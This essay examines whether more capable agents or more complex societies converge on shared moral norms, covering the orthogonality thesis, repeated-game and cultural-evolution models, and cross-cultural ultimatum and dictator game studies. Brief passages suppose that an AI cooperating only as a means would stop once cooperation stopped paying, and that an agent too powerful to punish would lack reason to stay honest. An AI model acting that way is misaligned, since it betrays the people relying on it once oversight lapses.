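# Do More Capable Agents and More Complex Societies Converge on the Same Moral Norms?

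## The claim, the games and what would count as convergence

Moral convergence is a narrowing of the differences between the norms that agents or societies live by. A norm here is a rule of conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow and may enforce, such as how to share a windfall. Philosophers have long argued over whether human societies are converging and what convergence would prove. Since the 1990s anthropologists and economists have added measurements, mostly by asking people in very different societies to divide real money with someone they cannot identify. Artificial intelligence researchers also study the question, because the answer bears on whether a very capable machine would come to share human moral standards without anyone building them in.

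### Two versions of the claim

The claim that moral norms converge has a capability version and an institutional version. Capability is how well an agent can reason, predict and reach its goals, whatever those goals are. In the capability version, agents with more of it arrive at the same norms wherever they start. In the institutional version, societies that trade and govern on a large scale develop similar norms because their markets, laws, religions and political bodies need them. People often treat the two versions as one, partly because societies with big markets also tend to have a lot of schooling, so either schooling or markets could explain the same change.

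Several philosophers hold the capability version, and Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* sets out their arguments in order to criticise them. Michael Smith thinks that moral argument has tended to bring people into agreement, and that the best explanation is that there are moral truths which reasoning can find. Peter Singer asks whether the slow widening of moral concern from one's own group to everybody is an accident of history or "the direction in which our capacity to reason leads us". Michael Huemer points to the decline of slavery, torture and conquest, and holds that people who shed their biases can see moral truths much as they see mathematical ones. Others apply the argument to machines. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) cites A. Kornai, who starts from Alan Gewirth's claim that any agent must, to be consistent, respect the freedom and well-being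 of other agents. It also cites a paper by Waser in which certain moralities are "attractors" that an artificial mind would drift towards, given mild constraints at the start.

The institutional version doesn't require anyone to reason better than a forager does. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich et al., 2010) tries to explain how large societies hold together. Help between relatives and the trading of favours between acquaintances explain much of how primates get along, but neither extends easily to a city full of strangers. The paper proposes that some societies acquired norms of fair dealing with people outside one's own circle. Such norms make trade easier, since buyers and sellers spend less effort guarding against cheats, and societies that have them grow. Other societies then adopt the norms through conquest, by imitating successful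 neighbours, or because their leaders see the advantage. World religions may help, for example through the threat of hell. Community size also matters. In a village everyone knows who behaved badly and can refuse to help that person, but reputation works less well as numbers rise, so a large community needs members who will punish wrongdoers even at a loss to themselves.

The account predicts only that fairness towards strangers will rise. Predicting convergence requires the further premise that only a narrow range of norms can support a large market. If a large market can run equally well on several different ideas of a fair split, societies could all become more generous to strangers and still differ as much as before.

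We cannot tell the two versions apart from history alone, because opinions can also converge for reasons unrelated to good reasoning, which Hassan calls arational causes. In a 1936 experiment by the psychologist M. A. Sherif, people in a dark room watched a spot of light that appeared to move. They disagreed about the movement until they had to describe it in front of the group, and then their reports converged. Power can have the same effect on a larger scale, without anyone having to win an argument. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the long-run effects of AI, gives the example of the Mormon Church, which had endorsed polygamy. The United States government pressed the church to stop, and in 1890 its president announced a revelation against plural marriage, which moved the church towards the majority view. Most Mormons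 now disapprove of the practice.

Either version can seem to count against the orthogonality thesis, but does not straightforwardly refute it. Bostrom (2012) formulated the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, which is a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and his examples include a brilliant machine that cares only about counting the grains of sand on one island. If better reasoners reliably reach the same norms, then intelligence seems to influence goals, and such a machine starts to look unlikely. If complex societies reliably instil the same norms, then powerful agents who trade and cooperate with one another might acquire those norms too. However, the thesis concerns which minds are possible,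 not which are common, and agents with different final goals may well use the same means to pursue them.

### Behaviour, motive and reflection

Suppose two shopkeepers both return the extra money when a customer overpays, so their behaviour has converged. The first does it because cheating would lose him customers, and he would keep the money if a tourist leaving town overpaid. The second would return the tourist's money too. Only the second has internalised the norm, meaning that he follows it for its own sake even when no one could punish him for breaking it. An observer who watches the shops only on ordinary days cannot tell the two apart.

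Whether people would hold the same values on reflection is a separate question. Both shopkeepers might be sincerely honest and still disagree, after long thought, about what honesty is good for and when it should give way. Forethought argues that much present moral agreement is shallow in this way. Someone who thinks only pleasure makes a life go well and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences do will both vote for hospitals, because health serves both ends. But if each had enough power to perfect a life by their own standard, the two lives would look very different. Forethought compares moral reflection to walking: people who start at the same spot and go ten metres in different directions are still close together, but they could be far apart after a hundred miles. Disagreement can be shallow too. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different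 consequences, and would agree if they had the same facts.

The philosophers who defend the capability version are mainly interested in convergence on reflection. The institutional version best fits convergence in behaviour, although Henrich's team also proposes that people gradually internalise the norms their institutions reward. Convergence in behaviour is by itself very little evidence against the orthogonality thesis because, as Armstrong remarks, an AI that cooperated as a means would stop once cooperation was no longer useful. But Bostrom describes how outside pressure could change final goals. An agent that loses good deals because nobody trusts it might choose to make keeping its commitments a final goal, and let others verify the change.

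### A shift is not a convergence

On any measure, norms converge when the spread between societies shrinks, whatever happens to the average, but studies of moral change often report only the average. Suppose that people in three simple societies offer strangers, on average, 26, 40 and 58 per cent of a sum of money. The mean of the three is about 41 per cent, and the gap between the lowest and highest is 32 points. If the offers in three complex societies are 44, 45 and 46 per cent, the societies have converged, because the gap has shrunk to 2 points, even though the mean has risen only to 45. If the offers are instead 34, 48 and 62 per cent, the mean has risen further, to 48, but the gap is still 28 points. The complex societies are then more generous overall but differ from each other about as much as the simple ones did.

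A graph of offers against social complexity would slope upwards in both cases, and more steeply in the case without convergence. So a correlation between complexity and generosity, however strong, cannot establish convergence. That requires checking how widely the complex societies scatter around the line.

In small samples, chance can hide real differences between societies' average offers. If individual offers typically differ from their society's mean by 20 percentage points, the average from a sample of 30 people will typically be off by three or four points, which is enough to obscure a true gap of 2 points between societies. Some narrowing may also occur simply because few people anywhere give strangers much more than half, which leaves less room for averages to differ as they approach 50 per cent.

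### The three games

Most of the cross-cultural measurements come from three short games in which players are anonymous to one another, play once and take home real money. *Game Procedures and Protocols*, the field manual for a second round of studies in small-scale societies, sets the stake at about a day's local wage, which a player divides in steps of one tenth. It forbids deception and requires players to pass a test of understanding before they play. A local interpreter must turn away while a player makes an offer, so that no neighbour learns of it. For illustration, a stake of $100 makes the arithmetic easy.

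In the dictator game, player 1 divides the $100 between himself and player 2, and player 2 must accept the split. A player who cares only about money keeps everything.

In the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth and colleagues introduced in 1982, player 1 proposes a split and player 2 can accept or refuse it. If player 2 accepts, both get their shares, and if player 2 refuses, both get nothing. A player 2 who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, because even $10 is better than nothing. An equally selfish player 1 who foresees this offers $10 and keeps $90. Game theorists call an outcome an equilibrium if no player could gain by changing only their own strategy. The ultimatum game has many equilibria, as Krakovská, Hanel and Broom (2025) point out in *Fairness in the multi-proposer-multi-responder ultimatum game*. If player 2 will refuse anything under $40, for example, player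 1 does best to offer $40, and the same holds for any other minimum. Predicting a tiny offer requires the further assumption that player 2 would never carry out a threat that costs money.

The third-party punishment game adds an observer, player 3, to the dictator game. Player 3 receives $50 and may spend $10 of it to take $30 from player 1. Suppose player 1 gives player 2 $10 and keeps $90. If player 3 punishes, the three end with $60, $10 and $40; otherwise, they end with $90, $10 and $50. If players 1 and 3 care only about money, player 3 never punishes, and player 1, knowing this, gives nothing.

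Students in industrial societies play differently. In the ultimatum game, their most common offers are between 40 and 50 per cent, and responders refuse offers below 20 per cent about half the time, according to Krakovská and colleagues' summary of the literature. Higher stakes need not change this. Ensminger and Henrich's *Introduction, Project History, and Guide to the Volume* (2014) describes a session over $160 in which all but one of the graduate students at the University of California, Los Angeles, split the money equally. Fehr and Fischbacher's *Third Party Punishment and Social Norms* reports an early experiment in which almost two-thirds of observers paid to punish unfair divisions, and punished more the more unfair the division was.

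*Fairness Without Punishment* (Henrich and Henrich, 2014) reports results for all three games under one protocol, with undergraduates at Emory University in Atlanta as participants. The table shows these results on the $100 scale.

| Game | Pure money-maximisers | Emory students |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator | Divider gives nothing | Average gift $32 |
| Ultimatum | Proposer offers $10; responder accepts any positive offer | Average offer $41; all refuse $0 and over 40 per cent refuse $10 |
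| Third-party punishment | Divider gives nothing; observer never pays | Average gift $27; 55 per cent of observers pay to punish a gift of $0 |

In the last row, gifts at Emory were lower under the threat of a fine than in the dictator game, though one would expect the threat to raise them. The same drop occurred at many of the project's other sites, and Henrich's team left the reason open.

### Reading motives from offers

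Before player 2 learns what player 1 has proposed, the experimenters ask whether player 2 would accept each possible offer, from $0 to $100 in steps of $10. The answers are binding. This lets the experimenters learn how people would respond to very low offers even in places where nobody makes them. They summarize the answers as a minimum acceptable offer, which is the lowest offer, up to half the sum, that the player would accept. Someone who would refuse $0 and $10 but accept anything higher has a minimum acceptable offer of $20, and someone who would accept any offer has a minimum of $0. Observers in the third-party game are asked about the same offers, and their figure is the lowest offer they would leave unpunished.

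Reducing a responder's choices to the lowest offer they would accept loses a little information. When Henrich and Henrich ran the games in two villages on Yasawa Island in Fiji, a fifth of the responders said they would refuse an offer of the entire sum, which a minimum cannot show.

An ultimatum offer is hard to interpret because even a selfish proposer will offer a decent share if they expect a low offer to be refused. In the dictator game the other player cannot refuse, so Henrich's team reads a dictator offer as the purer sign of an internalised motive. A player may still care what the experimenter thinks, though.

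The Fijian villagers on Yasawa and the students at Emory made similar offers in the ultimatum game, averaging $39 and $41, but differed sharply in what they would accept. Over 70 per cent of the villagers would have accepted an offer of $0, which every student refused. Henrich and Henrich used the refusals to work out which offer would have earned a selfish proposer the most. On Yasawa it was $10, which about 85 per cent of responders would accept, giving the proposer expected earnings of roughly $77 (85 per cent of $90). At Emory it was $30, with expected earnings of $59. A student who offered $41 was therefore not far from the selfish optimum, while a villager who offered $39 was giving up a good deal of money. Judged by ultimatum offers alone, the two groups had converged, but they probably had different reasons for offering so much. Even so, the dictator gifts, $35 on Yasawa and $32 at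 Emory, suggest that the students were not merely afraid of refusal.

### What each version predicts

If capability drives convergence, people who reason well should differ less from one another in their norms than people who reason badly, even when they grew up under different institutions. This should show in dictator offers and in considered judgements, where fear of punishment cannot produce it. Raising capability while holding institutions fixed should also bring agents closer together. This version would lose support if very capable agents differed as much as everyone else, or if extra capability only made each of them better at getting what it already wanted. Capable players might also all give nothing. Their behaviour would then have converged on the choice that maximises their own money, which is not the kind of convergence Singer or Huemer had in mind.

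If institutions drive convergence, societies with similar markets, religions and community sizes should play the games similarly even when they share no history, and large trading societies should differ less among themselves than small self-sufficient ones do. Norms should also change when a market or a legal system arrives, even if people reason no better than before. Henrich's team predicts, more specifically, that willingness to punish should rise with community size. Their finding that offers rise with market integration across fifteen populations fits the idea that institutions shape norms, but it doesn't show whether large trading societies differ less among themselves. The finding is also evidence against the rival view that people everywhere have an inborn sense of fairness, suited to small bands, and misapply it to strangers, because offers should then vary much less between societies.

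If educated city-dwellers gave more than foragers, that would fit both versions of the claim equally well. Better tests let one cause vary while holding the other fixed, by comparing quicker and slower reasoners in the same town, a village before and after the road to market opens, or AI models of different strength with the same training.

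## What models of bargaining and cultural evolution predict

Game theory gives good reason to expect selfish agents to cooperate if they deal with one another repeatedly, but much less reason to expect them to cooperate on the same terms everywhere. Most games that resemble social life have many equilibria, and the payoffs alone rarely determine which one the agents reach.

### Cooperation without goodwill

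In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two traders exchange sealed parcels once a month, and each can send good merchandise or junk. If both send good merchandise, each gains 3, and if both send junk, each gains 1. If only one sends junk, the cheat gains 5 and the honest trader gets 0. In a single exchange, a trader gains more by cheating whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so two selfish traders both cheat and gain 1 each.

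Now suppose the exchange continues, and let w be the weight each trader puts on next month's gains relative to this month's. If w is 0.9, a gain of 10 next month counts for as much as 9 today, perhaps because the trader is impatient, or because there is one chance in ten that the trade will have ended by then. Each trader stays honest until the other cheats, and from then on sends junk forever. Staying honest is worth

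3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w).

Cheating brings 5 now and 1 in every later month, which is worth 5 + w/(1 − w). Multiplying both by (1 − w), honesty is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − w) + w, which means

w ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

At a weight of 0.9, honesty is worth 30 and cheating only 14. At a weight of 0.25, honesty is worth 4 and cheating about 5.3, so the arrangement does not last.

The traders don't need to like each other or want the same things, but each must be able to detect and punish the other's cheating. An agent too powerful to punish would therefore not have this reason to stay honest.

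Many other arrangements are also equilibria at a weight of 0.9. If both traders expect junk, neither gains by sending good merchandise, so permanent cheating is an equilibrium. A lopsided deal is one too. The senior trader openly cheats every second month, the junior trader always stays honest, and both switch to junk forever if either breaks the pattern. The senior trader averages 4 a month and the junior 1.5. The junior trader accepts this because sending junk would bring at most one good month, followed by 1 a month after that.

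The general result is the folk theorem. If players care enough about the future and can see what the others have done, any average payoffs the game can produce can be sustained in some equilibrium, provided each player gets more than the worst the others could force on that player. In the traders' game the worst is 1, since a trader who always sends junk can't do worse than that. The possible equilibria include fair deals, exploitative deals and many wasteful outcomes. *The Puzzle of Prosociality* (Gintis, 2001) shows that norms can be stable even if they leave both the individual and the group worse off. It uses a different model, in which people learn norms as well as copying successful behavior.

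This is a problem for the claim that more capable agents converge on the same norms. A more capable trader will identify the stable arrangements faster, but there are a great many of them, and the best one to follow depends on which one the other trader expects.

The ultimatum game likewise has many equilibria, even without repetition, because a proposer does best to match whatever minimum responders insist on, and responders then gain nothing by changing that minimum. If proposers offer $60, a responder who raised her minimum above that would lose the $60, and one who lowered it would still get $60. The threat to refuse costs responders nothing as long as proposers believe it. Refusing a low offer does cost money, but even a selfish responder might do it if future proposers would hear about it, because they might then offer her more.

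### Punishment can hold almost any custom in place

In a larger group, the threat of punishment can come from everyone at once. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled this case mathematically in their 1992 paper *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. They found that if punishment hurts enough and people also punish those who fail to punish, almost any behaviour can be stable once it is common, whether or not it benefits the group.

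Suppose a village expects every household to hold a yearly feast at which most of the food spoils. The feast costs a household 4 days' wages and benefits nobody. A household that skips it has a 50 per cent chance of being fined 10 days' wages, so the expected fine is 5. Each household therefore holds the feast, even though all of them would be better off if they dropped the custom together. If enforcement became lax enough that the chance of a fine fell below 40 per cent, the expected fine would be less than the cost of the feast and households would stop. The same village, with the same people and food supply, can therefore have the custom or not, depending on what its members expect of one another.

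Someone still has to impose the fine. Villagers who obey the rule but leave the punishing to others save themselves trouble, so if people copy whoever does best, punishers should die out (Henrich and Boyd 2001). In Boyd and Richerson's model, people who refuse to punish are fined too. If imposing a fine costs 1 and refusing brings an expected fine of 5, people impose it. Henrich and Boyd found that a weaker force, a mild tendency to copy the majority, may be enough to keep punishment common. When nearly everyone complies, punishers rarely have to act, so they do only slightly worse than those who leave the punishing to others.

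Real customs may persist this way. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* (Espín, Brañas-Garza and colleagues, 2022) gives food taboos, clothing customs and female genital cutting as examples of customs that punishment and reputation can sustain.

*Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2017) reports a direct experimental test. People in groups of four could contribute money to a common pot over a series of rounds. In the usual version of this game the pot grows, so contributing helps the group. Here, each unit contributed returned only 0.8 units, shared among the four, so contributing nothing was best for everybody. Without punishment, people contributed an average of 0.7 units a round. When they could pay to reduce one another's earnings, contributions rose to 3.4 units and people finished the experiment poorer. Punishers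 mostly targeted those who gave little.

In a second experiment, new participants read the instructions and earned money for guessing which contributions most others would call appropriate. More than half rated giving nothing as very inappropriate. They presumably brought this attitude from ordinary life, where contributing usually does some good. The study is therefore better evidence that punishment can sustain a norm that no longer serves a purpose than that groups will invent pointless norms. It's also unclear how long such a norm would last. Participants who had seen a record of earlier rounds disapproved less strongly of giving nothing, though the difference was clear only in groups that could not punish.

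### Competition, imitation and human nature

If punishment can stabilise almost any norm, something else has to explain why so many societies have useful ones. One candidate is competition between groups, which *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Richerson, Boyd and Henrich, 2003) calls cultural group selection. Punishment and copying the majority keep people within a group alike, which keeps neighbouring groups different. Groups whose norms happen to work well then expand at the expense of the rest. This doesn't require the losing group's members to die. In Highland New Guinea, war fairly often destroyed a clan as a social unit, but most of its members survived and joined other clans, where they took up new customs.

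Little is known about which norms the process favoured among the New Guinea clans. More is known about the Nuer and the Dinka, cattle-keeping peoples of southern Sudan. Nuer customs about the cattle a groom's family pays for a bride tied people into larger tribes, so the Nuer could field larger forces. They expanded rapidly into Dinka land in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and often absorbed the Dinka they defeated. Richerson, Baldini and colleagues (2016) argued that perhaps no existing alternative to cultural group selection fully explains human cooperation.

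Even if that is right, competition rewards whatever helps a group against its rivals, which may be loyalty to insiders and ruthlessness towards everyone else. The Nuer, for example, did not defeat the Dinka by treating them fairly. Competition also does little directly to favor one way of dividing things over another. A group whose members offer and accept $10 earns $100 per ultimatum game, the same as a group whose members split the money equally. A norm of fair division could still help a group indirectly if people refuse to trade with strangers when they expect a bad deal. Henrich's team uses a similar idea to explain why markets and fairness grow together, but it is a further assumption about trade.

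Societies can also copy successful neighbours, or attract migrants from less successful ones. Neither process requires fighting, and copying should make societies more alike if they all copy the same model. But imitators often can't tell which part of a neighbour's way of life made it rich, so they may adopt its style of dress as well as its courts. Copying can also be slow. Richerson and colleagues note that peoples with the same environment and technology often have quite different institutions, because complex traditions take a long time to form and to decay.

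Others think that human nature is the main limit on which norms people adopt. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015) represents this view. As Espín and colleagues describe it, people punish because, for most of human evolution, they nearly always dealt with relatives and others they would meet again, so punishing a cheat deterred future mistreatment. Modern people punish strangers because the same instinct misfires. If this is right, human norms should resemble one another because humans share an ancestry. An agent without that ancestry, however intelligent, would have no particular reason to arrive at the same norms.

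Espín and colleagues tested the two accounts with 320 people in five small towns in southern Spain, drawn from the *Gitanos* (Spanish Romani) and the majority population. The two populations have lived side by side for more than fifteen generations. In groups of four, participants contributed to a pot that benefited the group and could then pay to punish one another. In all-*Gitano* groups, people did not punish members who gave little. In mixed groups, both *Gitanos* and non-*Gitanos* harshly punished *Gitanos* who gave little. Espín and colleagues conclude that the majority were defending a rule that everyone should cooperate, while the *Gitanos* were defending the standing of their own people. One experiment can't settle why people punished, but this one suggests that neighbours can use the same punishment to enforce different norms.

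### Noisy learning and fair offers

A different approach is to ask which offers would emerge if people simply copied one another with errors. Rand, Tarnita and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game*, simulated a population of 100 players. Each had a fixed offer as proposer and a fixed minimum acceptable offer as responder, and played everyone else in both roles. After each round, one randomly chosen player copied another's strategy, with high earners more likely to be copied. Occasionally the player tried a random new strategy instead.

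The simulated players had no built-in preference for fairness. When they almost always copied the top earners, their offers and the minimum offers they would accept both fell to nearly nothing. With noisier copying, average offers settled at 30 to 50 per cent and minimums at 25 to 40 per cent, close to what people do in experiments.

Suppose two players take turns proposing how to split $100. One offers $40 and accepts no less than $40, while the other offers $20 and accepts no less than $20. When the first proposes, he keeps $60 and the second gets $40. When the second proposes, the first refuses the $20 and both get nothing, so the first finishes $20 ahead. A player who offers and demands more (up to half) outearns more kinds of opponent, but by a smaller margin. If new strategies are rare, so that at most two compete at once, the best compromise is to offer and demand one third.

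If new strategies are very common, players face opponents with all sorts of minimums, and they do best to offer half and accept anything. In between, Rand and colleagues derived a formula for the most common strategy when earnings have only a slight influence on who gets copied. Let N be the number of players and u the chance that a player who switches picks a random strategy. When Nu is greater than 1, the most common strategy is

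offer = (1 + Nu)/(4 + 2Nu), minimum = 1/(2 + Nu).

With 100 players and a 2 per cent chance, Nu is 2, so the offer is 37.5 per cent and the minimum is 25 per cent.

If anything, this model counts against the capability version. Players who can tell accurately who is doing well converge on selfish offers, and fair offers evolve only when players are rather bad at judging this. Rand and colleagues found a hint of the same pattern among 140 people recruited online to play for 40 cents. Those who said it was less clear which people around them were successful offered more and demanded more. However, a single survey question is a weak measure of how people learned to bargain, and the correlation could have other causes. The match between simulated and real offers is also less impressive than it looks, because adjusting the noise in the model can produce offers anywhere from almost nothing to about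 half. The model therefore also implies that two societies with different amounts of noise should settle on different offers.

The pattern of contacts in a society has a similar effect. Mosleh and Heydari (2017), in *Fair Topologies*, ran the same learning process on 26 networks, with 1,024 random starting points for each. Offers were highest in branching, tree-like networks and lowest where everyone dealt with everyone. Tight communities raised offers because fair players could cluster together and do well before meeting many selfish ones. Networks with a few well-connected hubs also had higher offers, but this effect vanished when no player started out offering or demanding more than half. The model leaves out the laws and reputations that come with real markets, so its result about dense contact may not contradict the idea that markets, which multiply contacts, make people more generous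 to strangers.

### Fairness as a way of choosing

Ken Binmore, an economist and game theorist, also studied noise. With John Gale and Larry Samuelson, he showed in 1995 that if responders experiment more than proposers, proposers have to make higher offers to be safe from refusal. His broader theory, set out in *Natural Justice* (2005), starts from the folk theorem, which implies that a group can have many stable arrangements. Quarrelling over which one to adopt is wasteful, and Binmore thinks fairness norms evolved to settle on one. A fair arrangement must be an equilibrium, since no one outside the group will enforce it.

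Binmore traces fairness to food sharing. A hunter who doesn't know whether he will be lucky tomorrow has reason to agree to share the catch, as insurance. People came to apply the same reasoning more widely, by asking what deal they would accept if they didn't know whose place they would occupy. The philosopher John Rawls called this imagined situation the original position. Binmore believes all humans reason this way.

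However, to use the original position, people need some way of weighing one person's gains against another's, and Binmore holds that this comes from their own society's history, including who has held power in it. Two villages might both ask what rent they would agree to if nobody knew who would be landlord and who tenant. If one village counts a landlord's loss of income as more serious than the other does, they will settle on different rents and both call the result fair. Binmore's account therefore predicts that societies will converge on the same form of moral reasoning, but it allows the results to vary a lot. It is hard to test because one can explain almost any division after the fact by assuming suitable weights.

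### Different ways to enforce the same rule

Even societies that agree cheating is wrong deal with cheats differently. Pashtun tribes have traditionally demanded violent revenge. Chinese clans shut a cheat out of future dealings, and Quechua farmers in the Andes relied on obligations to return help. In *The cultural foundations of cooperation enforcement*, Otto (2026) tries to explain such differences with a model in which one person trusts another, who can either accept a reward for honesty or take a larger sum by cheating. Victims can take revenge at some loss to themselves, and people can put effort into gossip.

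Gossip reduces the reward needed to keep people honest. Suppose cheating brings a gain of 1, people give the next round a weight of 0.9, nobody takes revenge, and moral duties apply to everyone. Without gossip, an honest partner must receive 1, the same as a cheater. If half the population hears about each act of cheating, a reward of about 0.18 is enough, because the cheater loses so many future partners.

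How much gossip is worth the effort depends on what people believe. Where they think they owe honesty only to their own group, they trade only within it, and a little gossip can cut a cheat off from nearly everyone. Patient people need less gossip, since even slight damage to their reputation worries them. Revenge is worthwhile only in an honour culture, where a victim who does nothing looks safe to cheat. There, patience makes revenge more likely, because the avenger accepts an immediate loss to be safer later.

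Otto compared these predictions with ethnographic records of 128 mostly preindustrial societies, and measured their beliefs by counting themes in their folklore. Societies with more universal moral ideas relied less on reputation. Where the measure of these ideas was one standard deviation higher, ethnographers were about 17 percentage points less likely to have recorded reputational punishment. Where honour beliefs were higher by a similar amount, customary revenge was nearly 20 points more likely. Otto reports the same general pattern in present-day surveys from 272 regions in 46 countries.

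Folklore is a rough guide to what people believed, and the beliefs may partly be a result of the punishments. Even with every control included, the historical comparisons leave more than half of the variation in either practice unexplained. Otto also takes the beliefs as given, so the model can't explain why one society came to prize honour and another didn't. But the model does suggest that a shared influence need not make societies more alike. Otto cites evidence that markets make people more patient. In the model, greater patience would strengthen revenge in an honour culture and have no effect on it elsewhere, so the same growth in trade could make two societies less alike.

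These models support the expectation that norms will be similar in function. Any society in which strangers trade needs some way to make cheating unprofitable. A society without one will probably trade less, and may end up copying its neighbours or being outcompeted by them. But the need to deter cheats doesn't determine what counts as a fair price, whether foreigners are entitled to it, or whether the penalty is a lawsuit or a feud. In the ultimatum game, we might therefore expect few large trading societies where people routinely offer strangers almost nothing. But all of these models are consistent with average offers in such societies ranging from 35 to 50 per cent, and with people in one society refusing offers that people in another would accept.

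## Bargaining games in small-scale societies

Until the mid-1990s, people seemed to play the ultimatum game much the same way everywhere. University students in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem, Tokyo and Yogyakarta most often offered half, and the average offer varied little between cities. In 1996, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich ran the game with the Machiguenga, who farm small forest clearings in the Peruvian Amazon. Their average offer was 26 per cent, and their most common offer was 15 per cent. More than three-quarters of their 21 offers were below 30 per cent, yet responders refused only one.

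Henrich knew the villagers, which might have affected how they played, so he repeated the game with graduate students at the University of California, Los Angeles, who also knew him. They offered 48 per cent. The Machiguenga result could still have been a fluke of one small sample. In 1997 twelve field researchers met several economists to redesign the experiments for people who could not read, and over the next two years the researchers ran them in fifteen small-scale societies in twelve countries. Three of these societies lived by foraging, six by slash-and-burn farming, four by herding and two by small-scale settled farming. *“Economic Man” in Cross-Cultural Perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports how 564 pairs of players divided sums worth at least a day's wages.

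### Offers from a quarter to more than half

Average offers varied far more than they had among students. The article gives the range as 26 to 58 per cent, but its table runs from 25 per cent among the Quichua of Ecuador to 57 per cent in the Indonesian whaling village of Lamalera. Proposers did not commonly offer the smallest possible amount in any of the societies. In about half of the societies, responders came closer than proposers to the textbook money-maximiser. The Tsimane of Bolivia accepted all 70 offers they received, although nearly half were for 30 per cent or less. By contrast, the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, refused 9 of the 21 offers of 20 per cent or less.

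Among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, many people offered more than half, which students almost never do, and responders refused these generous offers about as often as stingy ones. Overall, the Gnau refused 10 of 25 offers and the Au 8 of 30. In their villages, anyone who accepts a gift, even an unrequested one, takes on a debt. The giver can call it in at an awkward moment or in an unwelcome form, such as political support, and until then the receiver has lower status. People there often turn down very large gifts, and Henrich and colleagues think they brought this habit to the game.

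In Lamalera, 63 per cent of proposers offered exactly half and most of the others offered more. The villagers hunt whales from large canoes with crews of a dozen or more. One person cuts up each catch into shares fixed by custom for the harpooner, the crew, the sailmaker and others. The stake in the game was worth ten days' wages, so dividing it may have felt like dividing a whale. But there were only 19 proposers, and the procedure was unusual. Michael Alvard, who ran the game, used packs of cigarettes because money would have looked like gambling. He also showed responders invented offers, mostly low ones, to find out what they would refuse.

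Two peoples with similar livelihoods could play very differently, as the Aché of Paraguay and the Hadza did. The Aché lived entirely by foraging until a few decades before the study. An Aché hunter often leaves his kill outside the camp for others to find and takes no share of it. About 95 per cent of Aché proposers offered 40 per cent or more, and nobody refused an offer. The Hadza also share meat widely, but they do so because they fear gossip and ostracism. They complain about sharing, and hunters sometimes wait for nightfall to sneak meat into their shelters. Hadza proposers offered 33 per cent on average, and responders refused almost a quarter of all offers.

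Some proposers may simply have been afraid of refusal. To test this, the researchers estimated the offer that would have earned a proposer the most, as they later did in Fiji. Of the groups for which they could make an estimate, only the Hadza and the Sangu farmers of Tanzania offered about that much. The rest offered more. Ordinary dislike of risk can't explain the excess. The Shona of Zimbabwe, for example, would have to be so cautious that they valued a gamble worth $4.50 on average at only 4 cents. But proposers who had no idea what others would refuse, and assumed the worst, could have made offers about as high as the real ones. The dictator game rules out fear of refusal, but the researchers ran it in only three of the societies. The Orma, cattle herders in Kenya, gave 31 per cent, the Tsimane 32 and the Hadza 20.

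### Ranking societies by standing in line

To explain the differences, the researchers needed to compare the societies on several scales, but nobody had numbers for most of these scales. The fieldworkers therefore ranked the societies themselves (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2004, *Overview and Synthesis*). After a long discussion of what each scale should capture, they stood in a line, each representing the society he or she had studied. They compared their societies with their neighbours' and swapped places where the order looked wrong, until nobody wanted to move.

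One scale was payoffs to cooperation, meaning how much a livelihood depends on working with people outside the immediate family. Tsimane and Machiguenga families provide for themselves almost entirely, so they ranked at the bottom, and the whalers of Lamalera ranked at the top. Another was market integration, or how much people live by buying and selling. The Hadza ranked low because their lives would hardly change if markets disappeared, while the Orma, who often trade livestock and work for wages, ranked high. The fieldworkers also ranked the societies by how often people deal with strangers and by how much privacy they have. Henrich and Allen Johnson, an outside expert who had not seen the results, each ranked the societies by political complexity, and their rankings correlated at 0.9. Settlement size was the only factor the team could measure directly.

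Societies with more trade also tended to have more complex politics (a correlation of 0.91) and larger settlements (0.73). With so few societies, the team could not separate the effects of these three factors, so they averaged each society's ranks on them into an index called aggregate market integration. The name is a little misleading, because two-thirds of the index concerns politics and settlement size, which makes it closer to a measure of general institutional complexity.

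The researchers then looked for the equation that best predicted each society's average offer from its positions on two scales. In percentages of the sum, it is

average offer = 26.1 + 2.1 × payoffs to cooperation + 1.2 × aggregate market integration.

Lamalera scores 7 for cooperation and 9 for aggregate market integration, so the equation predicts an offer of 26.1 + 14.7 + 10.8, or about 52 per cent. The villagers offered 57. The Machiguenga score 1 and 4.5, so the equation predicts 34 per cent, but they offered 26. Together the two scales explain 47 per cent of the variance in average offers between societies, adjusted for the number of predictors. They don't explain the difference between the Achuar and the Quichua, who live side by side in Conambo, Ecuador, and often intermarry. The two peoples have almost the same scores, and the equation predicts an offer of about 31 per cent for both.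 The Achuar offered 43 and the Quichua 25, even though the experimenter had paired players from the two peoples at random.

In this round, payoffs to cooperation mattered at least as much as market integration, the more famous predictor of higher offers. A difference of one standard deviation in cooperation was associated with a difference of 0.53 standard deviations in offers, compared with 0.45 for aggregate market integration. The predicted offer rises by 12.6 points from the lowest cooperation score to the highest, and by 10.5 points from the lowest market score to the highest. The two scales were also almost unrelated to each other. These results fit poorly with the expectation that growing markets will make societies alike. If the equation is right, offers in two societies with equally developed markets could still differ by more than 12 points because one hunts whales in crews and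 the other farms in separate families.

Four years earlier, *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) had reported that payoffs to cooperation and market integration explained much more of the variance, 68 per cent. It used the plain market ranking rather than the later index, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the plain ranking was highly significant in 2001 and falls just short of statistical significance in the 2005 article when combined with cooperation. Some of the data had also changed. The average Aché offer, for example, fell from 51 per cent in the 2001 table to 48 per cent in the later one. The lower figure is the better one to cite because it comes from the later and fuller analysis, but the gap suggests how unstable a result from about fifteen data points can be.

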